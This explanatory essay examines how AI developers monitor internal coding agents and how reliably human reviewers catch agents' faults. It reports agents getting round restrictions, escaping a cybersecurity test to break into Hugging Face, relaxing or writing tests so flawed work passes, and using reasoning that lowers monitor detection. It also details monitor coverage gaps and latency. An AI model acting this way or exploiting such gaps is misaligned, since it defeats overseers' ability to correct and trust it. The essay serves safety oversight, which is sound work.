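In 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that AI companies should log all internal use of their models and check the logs for signs of misbehaviour. The logs are worth keeping even if most go unread at first, because a developer can search them later for a newly discovered kind of misconduct. Reading all the logs takes more computing power than keeping them, because another AI model has to do it.

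In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that does much of this supervision. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) called the disclosure a rare look at how a leading developer watches its own agents. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session after it ended, with access to the agent's tool use and its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. It compared these with the user's request and with OpenAI's security and compliance rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said that the more serious ones went to human review within 30 minutes.

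OpenAI reported that its monitor covered 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic, with most of the rest coming from unusual or local setups. Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. Tarre reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. That is six or seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team could read carefully, though the team would almost never see a typical engineer's session.

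The absence of top-level alerts is mildly reassuring. OpenAI said that the monitor had caught everything its employees had reported independently, as well as problems they had not reported. But employees report only what they notice, so this is a weak test of the monitor. The company found agents that were too eager to get round restrictions to finish a task, but no sign of sabotage or of scheming towards their own goals. In a later post on measuring alignment, OpenAI acknowledged that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

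OpenAI's researchers thought that their strongest models were the best monitors for now, partly because the misconduct they saw came from an excessive focus on completing the task. They accepted that using the same model to check its own work may not help if that model is inclined to misbehave. They also ran several monitors over each session, including older models.

The coverage figure applied to coding traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI* (2026), a report from the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI, OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those tests. An outside review later found that even within coding, about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unchecked between May and July.

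### What OpenAI changed after July

By August, OpenAI was extending its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggested a breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that it was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, this rule covered evaluations involving tools and reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for its results. After 7 August, it also covered all tool use by the stronger Astra model.

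OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. That substantial increase helps to explain why the system OpenAI described on 29 October starts with a check that needs little computing and uses more only on suspicious cases.

The October system has four layers. The first consists of activation probes, lightweight classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to favour false alarms over missed cases. It also passes on a random 5 per cent of the traffic they clear, because it is still working out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. In the second layer, a reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the case from the agent's full history and can run code in isolation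 to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a final layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before deciding whether to alert a person.

Internal Codex traffic goes to the reviewer model without first passing through the probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer checks the traffic whenever the agent hands control back to the user or summarises earlier work to free up space in its memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Until then, the agent in the example could work on the data program for some time before the reviewer checked its conduct. The agent also keeps working during a check unless an alert is serious enough to trigger a pause.

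Press accounts differ on what happens when the system finds a problem in an engineer's session. Business Today lists internal Codex use among the monitored activities and says the system alerts human responders, without mentioning an exception. NDTV Profit says high-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes "when paging is enabled". Diario TI explains that paging is available at any hour only for frontier training, is limited to working hours for other traffic, and is off for internal Codex traffic because of false alarms.

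The more specific account is probably right, and NDTV Profit's wording fits it. Both accounts can be true if a flagged Codex session still produces a report that someone reads later. In that case, the 15-minute figure doesn't apply to employees' ordinary coding, even though an agent may be changing the company's code during that work.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. By the time employees use the model for practical work, it has passed a safety review. This is a reasonable argument for giving training priority, but it is incomplete. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, while an employee can give an internally deployed model access to the internet and much else. The model may be less likely to misbehave at that stage,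 but it can do more damage if it does. A system that pages nobody about internal coding relies heavily on misbehavior being less likely.

The same post says that OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. This achieves much of what Adler wanted, at least at OpenAI. The company has also gone further in one respect, because it can now interrupt some work in progress. Since November it has had a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

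*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how a monitoring system can stop a researcher's job. The job must obtain an ID from Control Room and send it with every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, the monitoring system signals Control Room to withdraw that permission, and further requests then fail. Requests also fail if Control Room breaks down. Withdrawal doesn't take effect immediately because the system stores copies of earlier permissions to cope with the volume of requests. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

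The control is in the software that runs the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a working stop button. The 35-second shutdown is a small part of the total delay if a reviewer model first checks a session after an hour and a person reads its report the next morning. Control Room is for research workloads, which may not include an engineer's everyday Codex session.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

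Anthropic mainly reviews transcripts after the work is done. It uses monitors that are weaker than the models they check, according to a comparison of the three developers by Diario TI (2026), which takes its information on Anthropic from the August *Risk Report*, with data up to 15 July. A separate monitor checks training data for cheating. Anthropic says its monitors cover most high-risk internal use, but gives no percentage. The nearest figure is the estimate that about half of the text its agents process passes through a monitor at some point.

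A weaker monitor is less likely to share a new model's hidden faults, but it may not be able to interpret what the model is doing. OpenAI's tests support using stronger monitors. Those built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on its sister models, Terra and Luna. Diario TI notes OpenAI's caveat that part of this advantage came from tuning the monitoring instructions for Sol. Running both weaker and stronger monitors, as OpenAI said it did in March, seems sensible where a developer has the resources.

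Anthropic checked some of its traffic, including the traffic from its own cybersecurity incidents, only by sampling 0.2 per cent of it. If the sample is random, an agent that misbehaves in a single session has a 99.8 per cent chance of going unchecked. If agents do the same thing in 100 sessions, the chance that at least one is sampled is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰), and it takes nearly 350 sessions for that chance to reach 50 per cent. Sampling at this rate can estimate how often a common fault occurs, but it is a poor way to find a rare and serious one.

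The 50 high-priority cases that reach a person each week amount to about one for every 600 of the roughly 30,000 agents running at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. The ratio could be low because the agents behave well, because the monitors miss things, or because Anthropic sets a high bar for what a person should read. With so few cases, reviewers have time to study each one, but they may get to it late, since METR's October review found that human review lagged by days. In the example, the pull request could easily have been merged by then.

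Google DeepMind has disclosed less about daily practice. Its June 2026 roadmap treats agents as possible insider threats and adapts MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. DeepMind reviewed about a million completed coding tasks with an internal prototype and used what it learned to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of its agents. John Flynn, a security executive at the company, said part of the plan was already in production, though DeepMind hasn't specified which measures. Google took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks from agents used inside four developers. But Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's monitoring comparable to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

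DeepMind proposes judging a monitoring system by its coverage, its ability to detect misconduct and its response time. These are good measures, but no developer appears to report all three publicly. OpenAI gives the most detail about coverage and response time, but its October description included no detection rates.

Detection is the hardest to judge from outside, partly because all three developers rely heavily on reading the agent's chain of thought. An agent's explanation can make a bad action look reasonable to both a monitor and a person. According to METR, in one incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it couldn't.

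DeepMind also found that most of the events its prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal, not hostile intent, and OpenAI's March findings were similar. The employee who gave the instruction is often the best person to recognise a misunderstanding. When OpenAI monitors outside customers' agents, it can pause a conversation and show the user the details to review. High-priority alerts about its internal agents go to the security and training teams, who would have to ask the engineer whether she had intended the agent's action, such as relaxing a test.

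## How reliably do people catch an agent's mistakes?

A colleague who reviews the data-filtering program in the example has to notice that the agent relaxed a test. Long before coding agents existed, psychologists doubted that people do this kind of job well. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Designers automated because they thought operators were unreliable, yet they still expected those operators to watch the computer and step in when it failed. This was the hardest part of the old job, and a more reliable computer gave operators less practice at it.

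Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later experiments in 2010 and concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it. An engineer who runs several agents while doing her own work has the same competing demands on her attention. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that Bainbridge's evidence is industrial and applies to code review only by analogy.

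### Why people miss faults

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the instruments worse than participants without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to mention, and they followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Test results can serve as a similar aid for code reviewers, but they aren't reliable evidence that code is correct if the agent has edited the tests. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who oversee agents often assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual functions.

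Vigilance is the ability to keep looking for something that seldom happens. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. After half an hour, they were already missing more of the jumps.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short tasks. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, roughly as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In 1,000 images, they would miss about 35 tools in the first case and 3 in the second. Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of a more reliable agent's faults, though fewer faults get through overall.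 A reviewer who does well in a test full of planted bugs may do worse in ordinary work, where bugs are rarer.

Situational awareness means knowing what is going on and what it implies for what happens next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris showed in 1995 how automation can reduce it. Their participants made navigation decisions with an expert system that did varying amounts of the work. When the system failed, people who had let it do everything understood the situation less well and took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from actively solving a problem to watching the system solve it. An engineer who writes a matching routine herself learns which documents are hard to match. If an agent writes it, she may never learn that those cases exist, and then she won't think to check them.

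It is less clear how strongly this applies to skilled people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine experiments that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did realistic work, as they did in all four studies that found none. This counts against the view that experts are just as susceptible as other people. One possible explanation is that people check properly when they have a reason to. That would be good news for AI developers if their staff also have time to check.

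### What developers say about their reviewing

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of current users of coding agents, is the fullest recent account of how developers supervise agents. Wu and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, incomplete or implausibly fast responses, and those that failed attention checks. About half of the respondents used agents every day, and most lived in the United States. The survey did not aim for a representative sample.

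Of the 202 people who answered the question, 140 (69 per cent) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Fifty-five per cent found large changes hard to review, and 51 per cent found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

About half of respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, yet 61 per cent of these reviewers often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking at it closely. Among other respondents, 67 per cent did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70 per cent against 43), even after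 Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents. Some of these approvals may be sensible, since a familiar, harmless command needs little thought. But a developer can't assume that engineers who review code carefully also check what agents ask to do.

None of these figures measures what share of mistakes reviewers catch. Reviewers can report that the work is hard or that they skipped part of it, but they can't count the bugs they never noticed. The same limit applies to smaller surveys. In *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), 13 of 21 experienced users worried about subtle bugs that pass review. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) studied 73 users and found that they consider more severe failures harder to notice. These are reasonable worries from people who know the tools, and they help experimenters choose which faults to plant.

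### What experiments have measured

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how many known faults staff at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind catch in agents' work. The closest study is *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), in which 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers varied whether the code was labeled as written by a junior or senior author, and as written with or without AI.

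Butler and colleagues measured the ratings engineers gave, not how many bugs the engineers found. Comments were optional at first, and some participants left none even on faulty code, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one. An engineer who left no comment may still have noticed a problem, but in a real review the code's author would not have learned of it.

Engineers, nearly all of whom used AI to write code themselves, rated the code about equally whether or not the author had used AI. This is fair to the authors, but it gives no sign that an AI label makes reviewers more suspicious. The engineers rated identical code higher when it seemed to come from a senior engineer. At an AI developer, a pull request usually carries the name of the engineer who launched the agent. If the effect carries over, reviewers may be less critical of code from a senior engineer's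 agent than from a junior's, though the number of comments in the experiment didn't differ by rank.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed short Python files. All the code was human-written, but labels attributed some of it to AI. Participants looked at the code labelled as AI-written for up to 60 per cent longer, but their eye movements showed no sign that they read it more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them.

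*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday supervision. Thirty-six people did Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. Many had tried to check the code, but some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread the evidence in front of them.

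More exact numbers come from a different sort of task. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people supervising an agent that operates a web browser. In their opening study, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble, the final result was wrong in:

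- 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

These are failures of the person and agent together, so they don't directly show what share of errors people caught. They do show how badly supervision can go when the answer looks finished but one small assumption is wrong. For a later study with another 12 people, the researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

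Findings on security are similar. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them code with an AI assistant. None of the engineers asked for secure code in their first prompt, though some had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. They also trusted security-critical code about as much as routine boilerplate, and those who had trained before AI tools arrived did not reliably do better than the rest.

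It is hard to say whether staff at an AI developer would do better. They know their own codebase, unlike participants reviewing an unfamiliar 70-line file, and a mistake could waste weeks of model training. But faults were far more common in these experiments than they should be in a good agent's daily output, and Wolfe's results suggest that people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. The experiments give good reason to think that competent people often miss plausible errors, but they don't support using any particular catch rate in an argument about a developer's safety.

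### How much time is left for each change?

Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, according to Google research cited in *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026). That is four to six hours in a 40-hour week. Suppose an engineer spends five hours reviewing ten changes, or 30 minutes on each. If agents triple the number of changes while the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same, she has 10 minutes for each. Whatever the starting figures, tripling the changes cuts the time for each to a third.

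She could instead keep giving each change 30 minutes. That would take 15 hours a week, or 30 to 45 per cent of working time across Monperrus's range. This may be manageable if agents now write most of the code, because it frees hours that engineers used to spend typing. Larger increases would be harder to manage, such as the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's typical engineer merges. If the number of changes grew in proportion, reviewing at the old pace would take 80 to 120 per cent of the week, and keeping total review time at its old level would leave less than four minutes for each change.

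The number of faults that get through can grow faster than the number of changes if reviewers spend less time on each change. As an invented example, suppose 5 in every 100 changes contain a serious fault, and a reviewer catches 60 per cent of those faults when spending 30 minutes on each change but only 30 per cent when spending 10.

| | 100 changes, 30 minutes each | 300 changes, 10 minutes each |
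|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 5 | 15 |
| Caught | 3 | 4.5 |
| Missed | 2 | 10.5 |

With three times as many changes, about five times as many faults get through, or about ten instead of two. To bring that number back to two, the agents would have to make serious mistakes in only about 1 in 100 changes, instead of 5 in 100.

The reviewer might also read 100 of the 300 changes properly and let the rest through. If she picked them at random, she would catch three faults, which is worse than skimming everything. With these numbers, selective reading catches more faults than skimming only if the 100 changes she picks contain more than half of the faults. That seems achievable where risk is easy to see, for instance when a change touches the code that filters training data. It is harder when a dangerous edit is part of a routine clean-up.

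When a team refuses to rush its reviews, pull requests queue up. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined pull requests that five commercial agents had opened in public projects up to July 2025. Those from Claude Code waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. Public projects rely heavily on volunteers, so a company may review faster, but its agents can also open more pull requests while the first ones wait.

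### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argued in June 2026 that mandatory human review is untenable and that coding agents can do everything review is for: find defects, enforce a team's style, and spread knowledge of the code. An agent can read the whole project and its history, run the tests, and apply the same scrutiny at any hour. He calls the usual compromise, in which agents write code and people approve it, a dead end. In his view, people can't properly check hundreds of lines of plausible code, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Such review, he says, delays the work and gives the company only the appearance of assurance.

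He would replace the approval checkbox with automatic reports on tests, security and style, and have people step in when an agent is unsure or a change is risky. He accepts that agents may miss unfamiliar defects and that a reviewer from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code may share its blind spots, so he would use several independent reviewers, with specialised models for security. He would also keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

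His paper presents no new data, and part of his case rests on agents' success at fixing problems that someone has already reported, which is a different skill from noticing unreported ones. But later evidence on reviewing supports his case. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 changes from public projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. The best agent named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9 per cent of cases, compared with 47.7 per cent for the best model of five months earlier. It also found 64.2 per cent of the bugs that people had discovered only after the change was merged, which had got past whatever human review the changes received.

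That last figure is strong evidence for adding agent reviewers but weaker evidence for removing people, because the test has no fair human score to compare with. The group of bugs found before merging contains only bugs that people caught, and the best agent missed about a fifth of them. Results also dropped sharply on a large company's private code, where reviewers more often needed knowledge of the wider project. Anthropic estimates that its own reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents, which may reflect the same difficulty.

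Recognising some faults requires knowing what the code is supposed to do. In a small set of experiments, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude found textbook bugs, such as miscounting by one, every time, but its detection rate for bugs that required specialist knowledge ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. All five AI reviews of a function that calculated interest rates between known points declared the faulty method correct and objected to something else. Each experiment used only five short functions, so the percentages mean little, but a person who knows the subject could have spotted the interest-rate error at a glance.

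Giving people an AI review to work from doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers with AI-written reviews found more minor problems, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. False alarms also take up time, and a reviewer with ten minutes for a change can't investigate many of them. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to the review tool CodeRabbit and found that 35.8 per cent of the issues the tool raised were false positives.

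*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, October 2026) examines what happens when someone delegates most of the reviewing. It describes a working platform for a healthcare practice. The platform's operator had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't realistically review the code. One agent wrote the code, separate agents reviewed each change without seeing the earlier conversation, and others carried out wider audits. The operator tried features in a test version and decided what went live.

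Several of the checks she relied on were faulty. Backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so it left out any check that didn't run. In the worst incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service. Ferris and Bonilla found the extra reviewers and monitors useful, but concluded that their outputs "could not be treated as ground truth".

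This is a serious problem for Monperrus's proposal, because his merge gate would depend on similar automatic reports. A gate based on a pass rate that leaves out missing checks would have let the change through. Several reviewers wouldn't necessarily help if they all read the same misleading report. But the case doesn't show that line-by-line reading is more reliable. It involved one operator and one platform, nobody compared her system with expert human review, and an expert reading code changes might not have noticed that an audit had stopped running either.

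Monperrus seems right about routine changes, at least where mistakes are easy to see and reverse. For an AI developer, his exception for high-risk changes could be very large, because it might include training code, safety tests and the monitors. The ten minutes per change would be more useful if people spent them on these high-risk changes and left routine updates to agents.

Someone must also check that the automatic reviewers work. The operator in the case study recreated a failure to see whether the test caught it. A developer could measure its human reviewers in a similar way, by planting harmless faults among real pull requests and counting how many the reviewers find. Airport security already inserts images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage, which measures how well screeners do and gives them something to find.

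## How can supervision weaken when nobody breaks a rule?

Planted faults show how well reviewers work at the time of the test. The result may no longer hold a few months later, even if nobody has become careless, because the agents, the amount of code and the rules around them keep changing. Even a developer with competent reviewers, accurate monitors and well-meaning agents can lose control of its code because of how they interact.

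Safety engineers have long studied accidents in which no part fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars brought ferry traffic in Washington state to a standstill. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The device and the ferries all worked as designed, but the ferries moved the parked cars while their engines were off, so the cars were disabled and could not drive off at the port.

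Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for ways that supervision of internal coding agents could weaken without anyone breaking a rule. They define loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes to a company's code, infrastructure or tests in time to prevent serious harm. They modelled a generic developer based on public documents and gave it a reasonable set of defences: monitors, sandboxes, restricted permissions, human code review and channels for reporting incidents. They then applied three methods, STECA, STPA and FRAM, to the developer's published rules, chain of command and daily work. They chose not to use fault trees and similar techniques, which trace an accident to a part that failed. They also ruled out numerical risk models, because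 there has been no catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate the numbers.

### Duties with no named owner

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a method for examining a system that has been described but not yet built. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) presented it as a tool for planning airspace. An analyst reads the plan and checks whether someone is responsible for each safety duty, whether that person can act and see the result, and whether two people could give conflicting orders. Under one US plan, air traffic controllers had to keep aircraft on their assigned paths and apart from each other. These goals conflict if another aircraft is in the way, so Fleming and Leveson proposed a rule that separation comes first.

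AI developers don't publish a single plan of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. These sources describe monitoring and code review in detail but contain much less about who is in charge. They don't identify who keeps the agent's access policy up to date, assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, pauses a model the company no longer trusts, or reports incidents to the regulator. Someone may well do each of these jobs, but California law requires the risk assessment, so outsiders have good reason to want to know who is responsible for it.

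The sources describe the mechanisms that enforce access limits, including lists of permitted commands, sandbox restrictions and tests of security-relevant code, but they don't identify who writes the policies behind them. A code reviewer judges one change at a time, so nobody in the published structure is responsible for noticing when many small exceptions together make a sandbox nearly useless.

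Carlucci and colleagues also found a named executive who can allow temporary internal use of a model before an audit is complete. Nobody is named as responsible for withdrawing a model already in use. Their claim that no named counterpart can narrow its use again is slightly overstated, because their own table says the same executive can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the company's *Preparedness Framework* and recommends safeguards, but a recommendation doesn't require anyone to withdraw a model.

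Developers do restrict internal use of their models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model after limited use revealed failures its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company temporarily slowed its scaling in August. So someone at OpenAI has this authority, but an engineer who thinks a model should be withdrawn needs to know whom to ask, and an auditor needs to know whom to question if nothing happened. The published rules may already have changed, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework.

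### An order to stop that comes too late

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst draws a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Each order can be dangerous in four ways: nobody gives it, someone gives it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it ends too soon or lasts too long.

In Carlucci and colleagues' diagram, a safety oversight team can stop an agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. A software engineer gives the agent instructions, changes its permissions, and can also stop it. The agent writes code and runs commands that change the company's codebase, which is at the bottom of the diagram. Orders travel down the diagram and information travels up, so people control the agent while it controls the codebase.

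Carlucci and colleagues list four reasons the oversight team's order to stop an agent can come too late: the warning arrives late, it is buried in routine data, the company's procedure for deciding what to do is slow, and automated systems have already picked up the harmful output. All four can happen in a single case. Suppose the agent speeding up the data filter relaxes a test at 2 pm, which hides that its new program discards useful documents.

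- **3 pm:** The session ends, and the monitor reads it and correctly flags the relaxed test. The flag joins a queue of mostly harmless cases.
- **5 pm:** A reviewer, who hasn't seen the flag, merges the change.
- **Overnight:** The new program filters a batch of training data, and another job starts to use it.
- **9 am:** An alert responder reads the flag and sees the problem at once, but company procedure requires her to consult a manager before she stops an agent.
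- **11 am:** The manager agrees. The order stops the agent, which is now busy with another task, within a minute.

The monitor's and the responder's assessments were both correct, and the stop order worked, but the order came 21 hours after the agent relaxed the test. A shorter queue might have helped, as might a rule against merging a change until someone has dealt with any flag on it, but a more accurate monitor wouldn't have helped.

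Carlucci and colleagues say that people must be able to detect any action that matters to safety and intervene faster than the agent works. Where they can't, the developer should slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up. In the example, this would have delayed the merge until the next morning and saved the training data. Holding back every harmless change for that long would slow development considerably, so a developer would probably want to reserve the rule for changes to things like training data and safety tests.

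### How small adjustments add up

*The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) describes FRAM, a method for looking for danger in work that is going normally. It starts from the idea that things go right and wrong in much the same way. People never have quite enough time or information, so they adjust how they work, and their adjustments are usually good enough. Occasionally several adjustments coincide and amplify one another. Hollnagel compares this to resonance in physics, where small forces applied at the right frequency can make a structure swing violently.

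Carlucci and colleagues divided the developer's work into six activities: the engineer's work with the agent, the agent's coding, the merging of changes, monitoring, and, in the background, running the computing infrastructure and setting policy. They then considered what would happen if several activities were at the poor end of acceptable at the same time. They had to depart from the standard method in one respect, because it assumes that technology behaves predictably and AI agents don't. They found four patterns of decay.

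**Controls can loosen together.** The people who set policy influence the engineer's habits, the agent's permissions, the review rules and the monitor's thresholds. Over several months, they may grant exceptions so that agents can finish their jobs, delete monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and leave the review rules unchanged as the number of pull requests grows. Each decision makes sense by itself, but pressure for productivity, fatigue from false alarms and growing trust in the agent push them all toward a smaller margin for error. Deleting the monitoring rules looks like the riskiest choice, because a rule against a rare disaster should almost never trigger.

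STPA, like FRAM, covers such decay, and Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World* has a section on how controls degrade over time. But an analyst who looks at one control action at a time could easily miss the pressure that weakens all the controls together.

**Oversight can lag behind a model upgrade.** When the company upgrades its agent, the agent's typical mistakes change immediately, but the monitor's thresholds are still set for the previous model. This is most likely to matter if staff receive the new model before testing is complete. The model that OpenAI paused is a similar case, although the checks that fell short there were pre-deployment tests, not monitors. Likewise, an engineer who has spent six months learning which jobs the old agent gets wrong will tend to look for the same mistakes in the new agent's work.

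**Agents can write the tests that check them.** An agent reads the existing codebase before it starts a task, then adds code, tests and documentation that later agents will read. Suppose the data-filtering agent wrongly treats two financial reports as duplicates because they differ only in their figures. It writes a test that expects this result and a note that explains it. The next agent takes both as a description of what the filter should do. Months later, a reviewer investigating the missing reports finds a passing test and a clear explanation, which make the error look intentional.

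Using a different model to write the tests may help less than one would expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people separately wrote programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents and again found that many failures were shared. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, and between models that are individually accurate. Both conditions apply when an AI company uses its own best models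 to write and test code. These experiments didn't examine agent-written tests directly, but a model that misreads a specification when it writes a program may well misread it again when it writes the test.

**The agent's explanation can anchor its reviewer.** A pull request usually arrives with the agent's account of what it changed and why. The reviewer reads this before or alongside the code, then tends to check whether the code does what the agent intended, not whether the intention was right. Carlucci and colleagues think this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time, but they offer no experiment to show how strong the effect is. The Mythos 5 incident that METR examined suggests that monitors can have the same weakness. A reviewer could read the code before the explanation, though she would still need to know what task the engineer had set.

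### When two checks miss the same faults

Agent-written tests and persuasive explanations are dangerous because they can make separate checks miss the same faults. Suppose a human reviewer and an automated check each miss 30 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. Now let q be the share that each check misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks always miss the same faults. The share that gets past both is:

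q² + ρq(1 − q)

The first term is the share of faults that both checks would miss if they were independent, and the second is the extra overlap (the covariance). With a correlation of 0.5, the share missed by both is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, or 19.5 per cent. That is more than twice the share for independent checks, although neither check has become worse on its own.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that pass both checks, out of 1,000 | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
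|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70% |
| 0.21 | 134 | 55% |
| 0.39 | 172 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 195 | 35% |
| 1 | 300 | 0% |

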